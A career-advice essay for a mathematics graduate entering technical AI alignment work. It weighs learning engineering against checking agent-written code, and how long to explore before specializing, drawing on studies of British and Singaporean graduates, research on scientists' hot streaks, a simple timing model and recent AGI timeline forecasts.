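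The most important uncertainty for the graduate is whether people can learn to check code without first writing a lot of it. Nobody seems to have tested this on alignment researchers. If people can't, a beginner who lets agents write all her code may never become good at checking it, which is the part of the work that still needs her. She would then have a new reason to learn engineering first, because writing code by hand would help her understand other code later.

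She could test how well she spots faulty experiments. An agent could write 20 small experiments, and a friend could plant a mistake in half of them, such as test data that leaks into the training set. She would then sort them into sound and faulty. If she only guessed, she would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would be good evidence of some skill. She might do worse on mistakes that agents make naturally, and tests that use flaws planted in models may have the same limitation. She would still learn more from this exercise than from another month of accepting code because it runs.

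Skills that take a long time to learn are riskier to learn when the technology is changing this fast. If she needs three years to become a good production engineer, she will have only two of her five years left to use the skill, and the job may be different by then. If she learns to run and check small experiments within a few months, she can use that skill for more than four years.

### Three entrants

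The graduate has a mathematics degree and some programming experience, so she would do best to start with about a month of basics and a few short projects while applying for fellowships and junior research jobs. She should write some of her code without help, partly to learn how to check an agent's code and partly because MATS still uses coding tests that detect AI assistance. If nobody offers her a place, or if her projects keep failing because she can't get the code right, an engineering job becomes a much better choice. She should look for one that lets her run experiments and have her work reviewed by an experienced colleague, since she could spend years on a company's website without learning much that a safety team needs.

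A 32-year-old who has spent eight years on large software systems already has most of the skill that the engineering-first plan would teach, and agents may make it more valuable. He could apply to safety teams now and learn the missing machine learning as he goes. If he wants to do production work, he may have to join an AI company as an ordinary engineer and move to its safety work later, so he should decide beforehand whether he would be willing to help make its models more capable. Engineering experience won't show him which research questions matter, so if he hopes to lead research one day, he needs practice choosing experiments more than another year of programming.

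Someone finishing a PhD in theoretical computer science who thinks alignment researchers have posed the problem badly has the best reason to begin with theory. She can already write proofs, and five years of engineering would make little use of what she knows. But she needs people who will tell her when an idea is vague or already known, because those yams and colleagues interviewed believed that connectors develop by arguing regularly with others who know the field. She should also learn to run small experiments, as most connectors can. A coding agent could help her test a prediction from her theory within days, and she could ask an engineer to check the code before she trusts the result.

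## How long to explore before specializing

A month of basics and a few short projects would get the graduate started, but she would still have to decide how many areas to try and when to stop. Almost everyone specializes eventually, so most people choosing between depth and breadth are deciding when to specialize.

### Exploring and exploiting

Researchers in computer science, psychology and management describe this choice as a trade-off between exploring and exploiting. People explore when they try something whose value they don't know, and exploit when they spend their time on the best option they have found so far. A year in a new area can show the graduate her match quality, meaning how well the work suits her, but she could have spent that year getting better at something else. What she learns is worth more the longer she has to use it. If she discovers at 23 that theory suits her,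 she could benefit for decades.

The economist Ofer Malamud built a model of this trade-off for university students, which he describes in *Discovering One's Talent* (2009). Each course adds to a student's skill in a field and also gives her a noisy signal of her match quality there. After n courses in a field, the weight she should give to her average result is

n / (n + σ²/σ₀²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in one course's signal and σ₀² is the variance of match quality across fields. The rest of the weight goes to what she expected before she started. In Malamud's simulations the noise variance is four times the other, so the weight is one third after two courses and 60% after six. Those values are only illustrative, but they show why the graduate shouldn't read too much into one successful interpretability project. She may have had a good mentor or an easy problem.

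### English and Scottish students

Malamud tested his model on people who graduated from British universities in 1980. English students chose a subject before they applied to university, and most universities made anyone who changed subject start again. Scottish students usually took several subjects for two years before choosing one. These rules had existed for generations, and few students crossed the border to study, so when most people specialized depended on where they grew up.

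He then checked whether graduates' first jobs were related to their subjects. Scottish students had less training in their final subject, so they had less to lose by leaving it. If university mainly teaches skills, they should have left more often. But if trying several subjects helped them choose well, they should have left less often, because they would have had fewer mistakes to correct.

Scottish graduates, who specialized later, were less likely to take a job unrelated to their subject. Of 3,427 Scottish graduates, 42% did so, compared with 49% of 10,455 English graduates. After Malamud adjusted for differences such as school grades and family background, his main estimates of the gap ranged from about 5 to 11 percentage points. Two further comparisons make other explanations less likely. He found no significant difference between Welsh and English graduates, who specialized equally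 early, or between people who took postgraduate degrees in England and in Scotland, where specialization happened at the same stage. Scottish students were also more likely to change subject at university (18% did, compared with 7% of English students), so a general reluctance to change their minds does not explain the gap.

The effect on pay was smaller. In *Breadth vs. Depth* (2010), Malamud used a survey of the same year's graduates and found that people who left their field started on about 7% less than those who stayed. Six years later the gap had disappeared. Average pay did not differ significantly between English and Scottish graduates at either point, although the survey included too few Scots to rule out a modest difference. Better matches may have made up for weaker skills, or the benefit may have been more enjoyable work rather than higher pay. People who chose too early also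 seem to have been able to recover within a few years.

*Depth or Diversity?* (Seah, Pan and Tan, 2025), a newer study, examined a 2007 rule change at the National University of Singapore that unexpectedly required honours students in arts and social sciences to take more courses in their main subject. It compared the change in their later earnings with the change for graduates of four other faculties. The narrower curriculum reduced earnings by an estimated 1.9% two years after graduation and 4.8% after six, but the first figure was not statistically significant and the second was significant only at the 10% level. Anything else that affected these graduates' pay but not pay in the other faculties could also have contributed.

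Seah and colleagues found little sign that the narrower graduates changed jobs less. Most of the gap came from slower pay growth within firms, so breadth may have helped by giving people a wider range of skills rather than by helping them find a better match.

These students were choosing between subjects as different as law and engineering, and they sampled several at once as part of a degree they were taking anyway. The graduate would learn less about her match quality by moving from interpretability to evaluations, and she would give up more by spending a full year on each. The British results are better evidence for trying very different kinds of work, which the search-and-match hypothesis also suggests.

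### Varied work followed by focus

Scientists go on exploring long after university. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, measured how varied people's work was before and during their hot streaks, the runs of high-impact work mentioned earlier. For scientists, they grouped each person's papers into topics according to shared references. They then calculated

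H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log n

where each p is the share of papers on one topic and n is the number of papers. If a scientist writes six papers on one topic, H is 0. If every paper is on a different topic, H is 1, and if she writes two papers on each of three topics, it is about 0.61.

John Fenn's H fell from 0.55 before his hot streak to 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionization, a technique for analysing large molecules. That work won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

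Liu and colleagues compared real careers with versions in which they moved the start of the hot streak to a random time. When people went from a period of varied work to a period of focus, a streak was more likely to begin at the change than in this baseline, by 19.2% for scientists, 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for film directors. These are relative increases, so a 10% chance would become about 12% for a scientist. Streaks were less likely than in the baseline both when varied work did not lead to focus and when focus did not follow varied work.

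The order of events doesn't show that exploring caused the streaks. A scientist who makes an important discovery will naturally drop her other topics to work on it, so the discovery could explain both the focus and the highly cited papers. The study also leaves out people with short careers.

The scientists in this study may have explored different topics without leaving their field. The graduate could do something similar within interpretability by working on several questions before she settles on one. The scientists usually didn't settle on their most recent, most cited or most frequent earlier topic. If she follows their example, she won't automatically choose the project that got the most attention.

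### A model of timing

The graduate can't learn from any of these studies how many areas to try. A simple model shows what the answer depends on, but it is only an illustration and isn't based on data.

Suppose her fit with each area is a random number between 0 and 1, and she learns it exactly by working there for a year. The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so her expected fit is 0.5 if she tries one area, 0.67 if she tries two and 0.75 if she tries three. She produces nothing in her first year in any area because she is learning the basics. After her trials she goes back to the best area, and her output per year is her fit multiplied by her years of depth there since the trials ended. If her work will be useful for T years in all, her expected total output is

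n/(n + 1) × (T − n)²/2

The last column of the table keeps the other assumptions but caps useful depth at three years, to represent a field where older knowledge continually goes out of date.

| Areas tried | T = 4 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 10, depth capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **2.3** | 20.3 | 90.3 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | **21.3** | 108.0 | **13.0** |
| 3 | 0.4 | 18.4 | **108.4** | 12.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 14.4 | 102.4 | 10.8 |

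With four years, she does best to stay in the first area she tries. A second trial becomes worthwhile at about eight and a half years, and a third at about nineteen and a half. If extra years of depth stop adding anything past a cap, she loses less by specializing late. With the cap, trying two areas is still best over ten years, but trying three becomes better than trying one.

She can decide after each trial whether to try another area, instead of fixing the number in advance. She should then leave the first area if her fit is below about 0.23 with a four-year horizon, 0.49 with ten years and 0.62 with twenty. So even with four years she should leave an area that suits her very badly, and with ten she should stay in an average one. Deciding as she goes raises her expected output over ten years from 21.3 to about 24.8.

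The model leaves out several things that matter:

- Some skills carry over between areas, which makes exploring cheaper. If her year in one area gave her half a year's head start in the next, two trials with a four-year horizon would yield 2.0 instead of 1.3. That is still less than she would get from one.
- Impressions of fit are noisy, as in Malamud's model, so each trial improves her choice by less than the table assumes.
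- Employers may see several short stints as a lack of focus, and a mentor who has known her for only a few months can't say much about her.
- Trials can be much shorter than a year.

The pivot penalty, the lower impact of researchers' work after they change direction, is another cost the model ignores.

### How long the horizon is

The horizon T is the number of years her own research will be useful. Much of the disagreement about T comes from differing forecasts of AI progress. If AI systems can soon do alignment research better than people, T may be very short.

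Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is the evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past.

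A panel of experts gave much later dates in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does come to agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

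The two groups forecast different milestones, and an AI could replace alignment researchers years before it outperforms every kind of professional. This difference explains only part of the gap between their forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues think the broader milestone could also arrive within about a year.

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Experts also underestimated it. In April and May 2026, the median expert on a survey panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and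 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

This is a reason to take short horizons seriously, but the people who forecast them have also changed their minds a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how researchers behind the *AI 2027* scenario moved their dates later during 2025, and how two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In August 2026, the most bullish forecaster among Lifland and colleagues gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, they all expected one in 2027. A graduate who changed her career plans after each update would struggle to finish anything.

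With a one-year horizon, she produces nothing in the model because she spends the whole year learning. She would do better to use the skills she already has. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues for work that could produce results within 6 to 12 months, much of it aimed at slowing or pausing AI development. His technical suggestions include measuring how fast AI is automating research and investigating incidents. She could probably use her mathematics and programming to assist a team that does this. A successful pause would also lengthen her horizon.

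She doesn't have to decide which forecast is right. If she considers 4 years and 20 years equally likely, trying two areas gives the highest average output, about 55 compared with 46 for one, because most of the output comes from the 20-year case. But if work done shortly before advanced AI arrives matters much more per year, she might want to do reasonably well in both cases. Staying in one area gives her 100% of the best possible output if she has 4 years and 83% if she has 20, while trying two gives her 59% and almost 100%. By that standard, staying in one area is safer, at least when each trial takes a year.

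### Cheap trials and costly ones

Shorter trials can make exploring worthwhile even with a short horizon. Suppose she tries areas for a month each, then spends a year learning the basics of the best one. With four years in all, four trials would give her an expected output of 2.8, compared with 2.3 if she went straight into one area. That assumes a month tells her exactly how well she fits. If the trials improved her choice by only half as much, three would be best, and her expected output would be about 5% higher than with none.

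A weekend project takes even less time, but she would learn mainly whether she can bear the daily work. She could spend one weekend trying to find what a small model represents internally, and another trying to prove a simple theorem about debate. It would be useful to learn that she dreads going back to one of them, but if she enjoys both, she still won't know how she would feel after three months without a result.

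Working with other people can make a short trial more informative. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026), a newcomer's summary of conversations with people in the field, recommends doing things, ideally with others, because beginners need to update their views quickly. An experienced partner can tell the graduate whether she is struggling because the area doesn't suit her or because everyone finds the first month hard.

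A fellowship of about three months gives her a mentor and a more realistic project, but waiting for a place may make it take far longer. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) notes that programmes run once or twice a year and that many of the coming winter's programmes had closed applications by October. If she waits six months for a place and does nothing else, the three-month trial takes nine months. She could use the wait for short projects in other areas, and she might find that she no longer wants the fellowship.

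A doctorate is the slowest way to test an area. Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in a June 2026 talk that the usual path from doctorate to permanent academic post looks risky if AGI could arrive within three years. A researcher might spend two years on a result that a new model could surpass with a single prompt, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). Sohl-Dickstein advised young researchers to choose directions that benefit as AI improves, including AI safety and interpretability.

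Phillip Isola, who supervises doctoral students at MIT, argues the opposite in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026). He tells students that their job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, so they can move with the frontier if it moves. He also expects people to need deep expertise for a long time, perhaps especially if AI becomes smarter than they are.

Their disagreement is partly about what a doctorate is for. A graduate who mainly wants the qualification gets nothing until the end, and a short horizon could make it worthless. If she wants time to do research with a good supervisor, she benefits from the first year and can explore several questions before settling on one. Before accepting a place, she could ask whether she would still be glad she had started if she had to leave after two years. That is more likely if her supervisor lets students change topics, which she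 can check by asking former students what they worked on in their first and last years.
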